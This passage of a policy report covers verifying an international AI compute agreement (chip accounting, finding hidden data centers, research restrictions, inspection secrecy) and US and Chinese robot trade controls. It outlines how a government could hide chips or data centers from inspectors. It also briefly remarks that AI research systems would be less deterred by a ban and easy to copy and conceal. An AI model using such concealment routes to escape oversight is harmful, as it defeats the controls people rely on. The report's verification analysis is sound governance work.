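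A shared inspectorate is more practical when many countries take part. Two countries can each send a team to the other, but if 100 countries all inspected one another, they would need 9,900 such arrangements. A shared inspectorate would need only 100, one with each country. A government accused of cheating would also find the inspectorate's results harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

International bodies are also eight to nine times as likely as individual countries to use remote monitoring. The IAEA uses cameras and electronic seals, and the organization for the nuclear test ban treaty has a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions. Equipment like this needs permanent staff and a steady budget, which an international body can provide more easily than a team that visits a few times a year.

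The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty both have many members and forbid interference with "national technical means", such as satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues are therefore wrong to report that all ten clauses protecting these means are in two-country treaties, and that it would be novel to include one in an AI treaty with many members. Negotiators of an AI treaty could adapt the existing language.

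### What carries over to AI chips

Chips are easier to account for than most nuclear material because inspectors count them instead of weighing them. An honest data center's records can therefore match its inventory exactly, and a thief cannot pass off missing chips as measurement error. But some methods of concealment work for both. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes replacing real fuel with dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe the first method, with dummy servers instead of dummy fuel.

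The "mailbox" would also work well for chips. A data center could submit a time-stamped inventory every week, before knowing whether an inspector was coming or which servers the inspector would choose. Managed access also suits data centers, because attestation lets an inspector confirm that a chip is genuine without seeing any customer's data.

Inspections at factory gates are harder to apply to AI chips. Nvidia is expected to make an average of about 16,000 AI chips a day this year, and each is small enough to carry out in a bag. Inspectors would do better to record serial numbers inside the few plants that package and test the chips.

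A safeguards goal for chips would also need to specify a number of chips and a deadline for detecting their loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. At half its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 495 trillion operations per second, so 1,000 of them would reach that limit in about 23 days, and 100 would take about eight months. Inspectors would have to check roughly every three weeks to detect the loss of 1,000 chips before someone could complete such a run.

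That deadline would not stay correct for long. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics, and the IAEA has used the same 8 kg figure for decades. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model, 1,000 chips could train it in 12 days. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997. Members of the chemical treaty took until 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to its strictest schedule, more than a year after an attack with one in England. They could do so without renegotiating the treaty because the schedules are in an annex that is easier to change. A treaty on chips should put its technical limits in a similar annex and set dates for reviewing them.

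Iraq's secret program shows the risk of relying on a chip registry. Inspectors could find every registered chip in place while an unregistered data center operated elsewhere. Satellites can look for the heat of a large site, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a government could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant. The difficulty of detecting such sites strengthens the case for tracking chips from the factory, including factories in China.

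Dual use is a more fundamental problem, though it is not unique to chips. Uranium and phosphorus trichloride also have large civilian markets. They are a fairer comparison for computing clusters than sarin, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues use as a contrast and which has no civilian use. But a country has to enrich reactor-grade uranium before using it in a bomb, which takes time and leaves traces. A data center can switch from medical research to a banned project by loading different software, and an inspector who counted its chips would notice no change.

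Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would be a serious obstacle to hiring people who can examine a company's code and recognize a disguised training run. It matters less for hardware checks, which a trained technician can do. The OPCW also makes most of its staff leave after seven years, but a body that struggled to hire experts would need to keep them longer.

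Nuclear safeguards are a weak precedent for inspections in the countries with the most AI chips. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so they accept safeguards voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the IAEA's conclusions about these states cover only selected facilities. The INF Treaty is a better model in this respect, because two rival powers accepted equal inspections of each other. Equal inspections would be harder to arrange for chips, because factories in Taiwan make most American-designed ones.

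Governments may also worry about what happens to the information inspectors collect. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their two attacks, which both followed IAEA findings. When the US government offered $20 million in November 2026 for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money could tempt inspectors to spy. A list of every large data center, with its exact location and number of chips, would be just as useful to a military planner as nuclear inspectors' information. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by having each government keep its own detailed list and commit to the contents in advance. Inspectors would then see only the entries they had chosen to check.

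## Inspecting AI computing under an international agreement

No international agreement limits AI computing yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could verify compliance with one. Inspectors would have less leverage than BIS has over a buyer who wants American chips, because the United States and China both already have many chips and can design more. Each country would admit the other's inspectors only by agreement and could later expel them.

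Each government would want to be sure that the other side was hiding nothing, and that foreign inspectors could not copy its own AI models or learn how its military uses them. These assurances are hard to combine. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some agreements.

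Equal rules would also burden the United States more than China. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power, so inspections would cover far more American capacity than Chinese.

### The steps most proposals share

The most complete proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models that need that much computation to train.

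Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared this draft with seven other proposals. Only four of the eight specify a ban, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The procedures are much more alike than the limits:

1. Each country declares its AI data centers and the chips in them.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center.
3. Inspectors count the existing chips and use cameras to make sure they stay where they are.
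4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing.
5. Governments look for data centers that nobody declared.
6. Members respond if they find a breach.

Declarations are only a starting point. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The second step is the most practical because, according to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips.

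To simplify the third step, the draft agreement would move chips into a limited number of monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth) together anywhere else. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The cap does less to enforce the lower limit of 10²² operations, which the same chips would pass in about two weeks.

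### What is possible now

The main reports disagree about how soon governments could verify an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three that rely on people and three that rely on equipment. The table compares its findings with those of the other three reports.

| Report | Possible now | Needs development |
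|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips that reliably report their own location: at least two years |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work | Secure chip features, network monitors and power sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | Pooling resources, and sharing chips or knowledge within political limits | Rules on what data centers compute: within five years of serious effort |
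| Scher and colleagues (draft agreement) | A halt to large training runs, with inspectors constantly on site | Chip features that would allow fewer inspections |

The last two rows seem to contradict each other. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Harack and colleagues say that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute.

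The proposals differ mainly in how much secrecy they allow. The draft agreement gives inspectors constant physical access to the chips. If the inspectors still have doubts, the site can turn chips off, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover this work without exposing it. Two governments could therefore check declared data centers today if they were willing to reveal a lot or turn off many chips. Years of development would mostly let them reveal less and keep more chips running.

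### Checking what chips are used for

Inspectors could account for how AI chips' time is used, much as nuclear plant operators account for nuclear material. This is one way to find out whether the chips are serving customers or training a banned model, which a count of the chips would not show.

A data center with 10,000 H100s provides 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.3% of the total. To rule out such a run, inspectors must confirm how almost 98% of the chip-hours were used. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the share falls to about 77%. A run of 10²⁶ would take 56 million chip-hours, more than the site can provide in that period. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, though it allows more powerful models.

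The three kinds of equipment that Baker and colleagues describe would supply this confirmation in different ways:

- **Chip features:** The chips keep protected records of the programs they run. This could leave the smallest margin of error, but a country would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed.
- **Network taps:** A device reads the data passing between chips, and software checks that it fits the declared work. Some versions could work with existing chips.
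- **Power sensors:** Meters show roughly how much work the chips did. Inspectors then repeat a sample of the declared work on other computers and check that the results match and the total adds up.

The third method needs a small data center that both sides trust, because the sample may contain secret models or data. No such center exists. Comparing results exactly is also difficult because the same AI model can give slightly different results when run twice on the same input. Baker and colleagues list these as research problems, along with building sensors and enclosures that neither side can tamper with.

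Scher and Thiergart favor the simpler measure of limiting communication between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text to users but would be too slow for the group to join others in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not the code.

A group of 128 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁵ operations by itself, but it could perform 10²⁴ in about six months. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the draft agreement would need smaller groups or additional checks.

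Slow connections also help protect the inspected country's AI models from being copied. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. Inspectors could accept a leak this slow instead of trying to seal the building perfectly, which would make the defenses much cheaper.

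Inspectors could not verify some rules just by counting operations. For example, a country might promise to test each new model for its ability to help make weapons before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model in use was the one tested. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI expects that checking only totals, such as the operations used in training, will not be enough.

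### Finding undeclared data centers

Epoch AI has mapped 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Its researchers find the sites through news, satellite images and their own earlier work, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Outsiders can therefore find data centers without anyone's consent, though the owners of these sites were mostly not trying to hide them. Epoch AI told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

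A secret site would have no public permits or press releases, so searchers would have to rely more on its appearance, heat and power use. Cooling equipment is the most useful visible sign. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would look odd.

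Smaller sites look more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and that one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In a test they cite, software that identifies data centers in satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods.

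Infrared images can also show whether a known building is operating, because thousands of chips cannot run without producing heat. According to DataCentreNews UK, the British company SatVu can take thermal images by day or night in which each pixel covers 3.5 meters, though SatVu sells these images and so has an interest in promoting them. The images do not show what the chips are computing, and factories also produce heat.

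Electricity records also cannot reliably distinguish data centers from some other industrial sites. Data centers tend to use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, and there may be between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors can therefore use grid data to list places to investigate, if the country's power companies share it. Comparing that list with satellite images would shorten it considerably.

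### A worked example of a secret site

Suppose a government wants to carry out a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. This is 100 times the limit in the draft agreement. The number of chips it needs is:

H100s = operations / (operations per second for each chip × seconds available)

At half its peak speed, or 495 trillion operations per second, an H100 performs about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The government therefore needs about 23,400 H100s. At 1.25 kilowatts each, they draw 29 megawatts, about as much as 27,000 American homes.

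The table repeats the calculation for other training runs. The last two columns assume that nobody tries to conceal the site.

| Operations in 100 days | H100s | Power | Satellite images | Grid data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 234 | 0.3 MW | Would not show it | Would not distinguish it from an ordinary business |
| 10²⁵ | 2,340 | 3 MW | Probably would not show it | Would show one of many similar loads |
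| 10²⁶ | 23,400 | 29 MW | Probably would show it | Would show a large load worth investigating |
| 10²⁷ | 234,000 | 290 MW | Almost certainly would show it | Would show an exceptionally large load |

The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ is far below what anyone could reliably detect from outside, so looking for buildings will not work and inspectors have to account for the chips themselves.

The result also depends on how long the government is willing to wait. Over a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take only 6,400 H100s and 8 megawatts, which is just below the size that satellites detect reliably.

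Newer chips use less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data center in Nebraska with 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, the equipment in the secret site would draw about 10 megawatts, excluding cooling. But if inspectors tracked new chips from the factory, a secret site would have to use older, less efficient ones.

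Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic and think searching for buildings may be effective only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. They assume a government would spend billions of dollars on cheating and could split a training run among several sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, however, argues that combining several detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems more plausible for a project that needs hundreds of people than for a small one.

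### Chips already sold

A secret project could use chips that companies bought before any agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The secret site in the example would need about 2% of those untraced chips.

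Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. A group of 23,400 H100s can perform the same training run whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. Scher and colleagues therefore disagree with people who think older chips will soon matter little because companies are adding so many new ones. Old chips also don't disappear quickly. At the failure rate in the Illinois study, fewer than 2% would fail in four years, although older chips may fail more often.

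To find AI chips, the draft agreement would combine mandatory reporting with sales records, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Owners of smuggled chips would have a particular reason not to report them, so governments would probably have to promise not to prosecute those who came forward. The search would take a lot of work at first, but it should get easier if inspectors tracked every new chip.

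An inventory of AI chips would never be complete, but inspectors could still try to keep the number of missing chips below what a dangerous training run requires. This is realistic if the run needs 200,000 chips and probably unrealistic if it needs 200.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 23,400 H100s today would take 7,800 next year and 2,600 the year after. A site with that many chips would draw about 3 megawatts instead of 29, and satellites would probably miss it.

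The draft agreement therefore also restricts research that makes AI more capable. This is its most intrusive part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too. They argue that without it, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they were monitoring ordinary consumer computers.

Research is much harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of those innovations. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. Confirming that an idea works at full scale usually takes far more computing power, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the later stages of research.

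Inspectors would otherwise have to focus on people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can contribute to the most advanced AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher suggests that searching someone's office or computer require a warrant from an international judge whom the host country has accepted.

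Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the computing power needed would fall by about 10% a year even at the higher figure, instead of by two-thirds. But AI systems are beginning to do more of the research themselves, and a ban may deter them less than it deters people who fear prison. They are also easy to copy and harder to find than people. An agreement would therefore have to control both researchers and access to AI systems that can do research.

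### Protecting secrets during inspections

The fear of espionage is reasonable, because an inspector with constant access to a data center has many opportunities to learn about it. Monitoring devices could reveal even more than inspectors, since a network tap reads the same data that a spy would want to steal.

The proposals would limit the information that leaves the building. Both countries would examine the monitoring equipment before installing it. Software could then analyze the data inside a secure enclosure and report only whether the data matched the declaration. Harack and colleagues also propose analyzing sensitive material in a data center that both countries have verified, possibly in a neutral location. They advise keeping AI chips away from military and other sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to enter them.

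These measures would make inspections more acceptable, but a country would still have to believe that its rival had not hidden a backdoor in the equipment. Opening and examining a random sample of devices would help. So would testing the equipment at commercial data centers before a treaty depends on it, since a leak there would do less damage.

Inspections could also concentrate power within a country. A government that knows where all the chips are and what they compute could use the information against political opponents or business rivals. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any use of equipment that can shut chips down. The draft agreement's threshold of 16 chips is much lower, so it would affect many more universities and small companies.

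### Responding to a breach

A country that refuses an inspection may be hiding a violation or only protecting an unrelated secret. Baker and colleagues suggest making the refusal a breach of procedure, so that other members can act without proving what is inside the building. Inspectors should still offer managed access or another way to settle the question, such as measuring the building's power use.

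If members confirm a violation, the draft agreement has them start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. They could later take stronger action to disrupt the project. Sanctions may take months to work, so they are useful only if inspectors discover the project early enough.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how inspections would change during a pause in AI development. It starts from Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which countries would train models only in inspected data centers. The paper finds that continued growth in computing power leaves less time to respond. If a country could secretly divert 1% of its chips, doubling its total would let the diverted chips finish the same training run in half the time. Inspectors would have to check more often, and the cost could eventually exceed what the countries were willing to pay.

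Limiting chip production would slow this effect. Koopmanschap and Barten found such limits in only two of the eight proposals, one of which is the draft agreement. Chipmakers would strongly oppose them, but a long pause may be hard to sustain without them.

### Political will

China and the United States agreed in September to open a communication channel on AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that they also agreed to a regular dialogue, with the next round planned for November. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô notes that they did not explain what would count as an incident or which agencies would use the channel.

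Neither the United States nor China has agreed to inspections. President Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not slow down, because it was ahead. China has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or to the best existing models.

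In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement is also an awkward starting point for inspections, because Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as the hardest to verify of the agreements they studied, even after five years of work.

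There is more support for developing the verification tools. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop technology for deliberately pacing AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by American and Chinese researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both can trust.

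Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for their full agreement and propose reaching it in stages, starting with measures that build confidence. The United States and China could each open one commercial data center to the other's inspectors for a few months. They could practice counting chips, test power sensors and see whether the equipment leaks information. Both countries would learn which of the proposed methods work without giving up any computing power.

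## Controlling trade in robots and their parts

Robots have been on export control lists for decades, but the older rules cover only a few specialized machines. In 2026 the United States and China both went much further. In July the United States stopped approving new foreign-made mobile robots for sale, and in November China announced license requirements for some legged robots.

### Robots for explosives and radiation

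Two entries on the Commerce Control List cover specialized robots. Entry 2B007 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an association of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The entry covers robots designed for places where munitions might explode, robots that can withstand more than 5,000 gray of radiation (about 5 gray is enough to kill most people), and robots built to work above 30,000 meters. Entry 2B207 comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and covers robots that meet safety standards for handling high explosives.

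An ordinary humanoid counts as a robot under these rules, because the definition includes almost any programmable machine that can move objects in three dimensions. But the two entries cover only robots built for particular conditions. A warehouse humanoid has no explosives certification or radiation-hardened electronics, so neither entry covers it, however capable it is. Another US entry, 2B997, covers many robots that use sensors to adjust their programs, but it mainly restricts sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

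### China's controls on legged robots

China has had a single list of controlled dual-use goods since December 2024, according to Han Kun (2025), a Chinese law firm. On 30 November 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the customs agency announced that they would add legged robots to it from 29 December. The full notice, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), sets these thresholds:

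| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight under rated load | 80 kg with battery, or 65 kg without | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump length | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Climbing height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

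A robot that reaches any of these thresholds needs a license. The communications test uses a Chinese term that normally refers to a two-way radio set, but the notice does not define it. If the term includes Wi-Fi, the test could cover nearly every robot.

One- and two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be combined into a controlled robot, so a 90 kg humanoid can leave China without a license for the hardware. Some reports missed this exemption. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the rules as curbs on advanced humanoids. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) explains that small humanoids are under the weight limit, but having two legs normally exempts a humanoid whatever its weight.

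Three robots from Unitree, one of China's largest robot makers, show how the tests work. The figures are from the company's specifications.

| Robot | Legs | Weight with battery | Top speed | License for the hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 4 | About 60 kg | About 22 km/h | Yes, because of its speed |
| Go2 | 4 | About 15 kg | Up to 18 km/h | Probably depends on how far it can jump |
| H1 | 2 | About 47 kg | About 12 km/h | No, because it has two legs |

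Daily Sabah's *China tightens robot export controls, Unitree shares slide* also identifies the B2 as over the speed limit. The B2's range of more than 15 km would be enough on its own to bring it under the controls. It is less clear whether they cover the Go2. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, expects Unitree's small four-legged robots to be exempt, according to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. But the Go2 might still be covered because of its ability to jump, since the 60 cm threshold is less than the robot's length.

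Weight is easy to check at a port, but speed and jumping distance are not. They also depend partly on software, so an update could push a robot over a threshold after it has left China. A chip's TPP, by contrast, follows from its design. To help customs officers, exporters whose robots come close to a threshold must declare that the robots are not controlled and give the exact figures. Customs can hold the shipment if it doubts the figures.

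### Joints, software and know-how

The notice also covers an integrated joint if its maximum torque, or turning force, exceeds 200 newton-meters, it produces more than 100 newton-meters per kilogram of its own weight, and its maker specially designed it for a controlled robot.

The third condition limits the effect on American humanoid makers. Unitree lists the H1's knee torque as 360 newton-meters and the motor's torque density as 189 newton-meters per kilogram, well over both limits. But the H1 is not a controlled robot, so a joint designed only for it needs no license, though an identical joint designed for the B2 would. If a company uses the same joint in both kinds of robot, it is unclear from the notice whether the joint needs a license.

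The controls on software and know-how apply to items designed for "all types" of legged robots, with no such exemption for humanoids. The software list covers operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud computers, and systems for collecting data and training models. The know-how list has ten entries, including the design of arms and dexterous hands, navigation, and the control of several robots working as a group. Motion-control know-how used in basic research is exempt.

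A humanoid's operating system could therefore need a license even if its hardware does not. The notice does not explain how the rules apply to software already installed on an exempt robot, or to later updates. If the ministry treated installed software as a separate export, the humanoid exemption would lose most of its effect.

The ministry says the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve applications that meet its requirements. The hardware thresholds fit that explanation fairly well, because four-legged robots are generally better than humanoids on rough ground. The software controls fit it less well, since they apply equally to a small research robot. Bloomberg calls the measure tit-for-tat. It came less than two weeks after the new US restrictions on renting AI chips and about two weeks before a planned summit between Trump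 and Xi. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that bargaining played a part.

China has a strong bargaining position. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Bloomberg. The Chinese government puts their share of four-legged robot sales at nearly 70%. It also counts more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half the world's total. A buyer refused by one Chinese maker could try another, but would have few other suppliers if the Chinese government barred them all from selling to it.

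### The US ban on new foreign models

The main American restriction comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk and cannot receive new authorizations. On 28 July 2026, after a decision by national security agencies, it added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list (FCC (2026)).

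The FCC's definition of advanced robotic devices covers robots that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), and have sensors, a network connection and control software. It excludes cars, drones, medical devices and fixed factory arms, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026). But it includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

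"Foreign-produced" is also broad. Cleary Trade Watch (2026) explains that a robot counts as American only if a company manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The share will rise to 75% in 2029. Researchers at the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that in 2025 the actuators for one humanoid, the units that move its limbs, cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 from elsewhere. The 65% rule then works out like this:

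- With $22,000 of Chinese actuators and no other foreign parts, all the components must cost more than $62,900 in total, because $22,000 is 35% of that.
- With $58,000 of Japanese actuators, they must cost more than $165,700.

The rule treats Japanese and Chinese parts alike, so an American company that switched from a Chinese supplier to a more expensive Japanese one would find it harder to qualify.

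Foreign makers can ask the Department of War (formerly Defense) for a "conditional approval". They have to disclose their owners and suppliers and present a plan to move production to the United States. The first approvals went to the Swedish lawn-mower maker Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse-robot maker ANSCER in September, and remain valid as long as the companies follow their plans (Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026)). Five more had followed by late October, four for American companies and one for a South Korean company (Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026)), so none of the seven went to a Chinese company.

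The security agencies had evidence that some robots were poorly secured. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) summarizes research on the UniPwn flaws, which let researchers take full control of four Unitree models, including the B2 and H1. An attack using these flaws could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth. In another case, someone gained access to cameras, microphones and floor plans from thousands of household robots.

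The ban does little about robots like these that are already in use. Models the FCC has authorized can stay on sale, and a waiver lets their makers keep fixing software flaws until at least January 2029. The FCC also notes that its action does not affect federal government purchases, where spying would arguably do the most damage. Moving a factory to the United States would make its supply chain more secure but would not by itself fix a robot's software. A security test for every robot, wherever it was made, would address the hacking risk more directly.

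Congress may close part of the gap in government purchasing rules. The House version of the 2027 defense bill includes the GUARD Act, which would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China. The act does not cover four-legged robots or purchases by other agencies. Cleary Trade Watch expects the act to have limited practical effect because the Pentagon already has similar purchasing restrictions.

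The third American measure is a possible tariff. After an investigation of more than a year, President Trump found on 28 October 2026 that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. He ordered trade talks instead of imposing tariffs, and officials must report back by about 26 April 2027, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The investigation covered the fixed factory arms that the FCC left out. Immediate tariffs would have hurt American manufacturers, which import most types of robots and industrial machinery (The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026)).

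### Import bans and export controls

Import bans are meant to protect a country from products used inside its borders or to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, while export controls are meant to keep products or know-how away from people abroad. The FCC's ban may keep a hackable robot out of an American warehouse, but it doesn't stop a foreign army from buying the same robot.

The two measures also affect different people. The FCC ban applies to every new foreign model that lacks an exemption, no matter who wants to buy it. Han Kun argues that the ban does far more harm than ordinary trade controls to companies that rely on the American market and update their products often. Export licenses let a government choose among buyers. China could approve a sale to a university in Illinois, delay one to Tesla and refuse one to a defense contractor without changing any rule.

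The FCC ban also reduces the leverage China gets from its own controls. An American company that already can't buy a new Chinese robot dog loses nothing if China refuses an export license. But the FCC's entry for robots covers only complete devices, unlike its entry for drones, which includes critical components. American robot makers can still import Chinese joints and motors, so China could hurt them by withholding these parts.

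### Where a control on parts would work

The table gives rough judgments of how much robot makers would suffer if a country withheld each part.

| Part | Who could withhold it | Alternatives | Effect of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China | Few, and new plants take years | High |
| Integrated joints | China | Other suppliers at more than twice the price | High on cost, medium on supply |
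| Precision gears | Japan | Chinese makers such as Leader Harmonious Drive | Medium |
| Onboard AI computers | United States | Weaker or Chinese-made chips | Medium |
| Touch sensors | No single country | Few good ones from anyone | Uncertain |
| Cameras | Japan | Many other suppliers | Low |
| Batteries | China | Cells made for electric cars | Low |

A large share of the battery market is not enough to control the supply of batteries for robots. A humanoid carries 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, so the cells in one 60-kilowatt-hour car battery could supply about 20 robots. Car-battery makers in South Korea and Japan could meet the robot industry's needs with a tiny part of their production.

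Joints matter more because they make up so much of a robot's cost. By Morgan Stanley's figures, losing Chinese suppliers would add about $36,000 to the cost of each humanoid. Elon Musk wants to build Tesla's Optimus humanoid for $20,000, less than the Chinese actuators alone cost in 2025. A well-funded company could absorb the extra cost for a few hundred prototypes but would struggle to absorb it for a mass-market product.

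American companies rely heavily on these suppliers. Raffaele Huang reports in *Under the skin of America's humanoid robots* (*The Wall Street Journal*, 2026) that Tesla was building a team in China to work with makers of sensors, motors and other parts for Optimus. A robot version of Olaf, the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*, which Nvidia's chief executive presented in March, used Unitree parts to move its neck and legs.

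Small parts are also harder to police than whole robots. A joint that just exceeds China's torque threshold can weigh less than 2 kg. Silicon Valley startups often bring parts back from China in suitcases, according to a report by The Information cited by the Ukrainian news site 24tv. Chinese customs could stop some of these parts, but not as easily as a container of 80 kg robots.

### Whether a robot's computer counts as an AI chip

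The United States has its best chance of controlling robot parts with onboard computers. One of the most powerful is Nvidia's Jetson Thor, designed for humanoids and released in 2025. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is 1,035 trillion without it. Its TPP is therefore:

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

Thor's TPP is about a quarter of the H100's and 86% of the 4,800 limit. A data-center chip with that TPP could need a license, depending on its performance density. But Nvidia makes Thor for robots, so it qualifies for the exemption for chips under 4,800 that are not meant for data centers.

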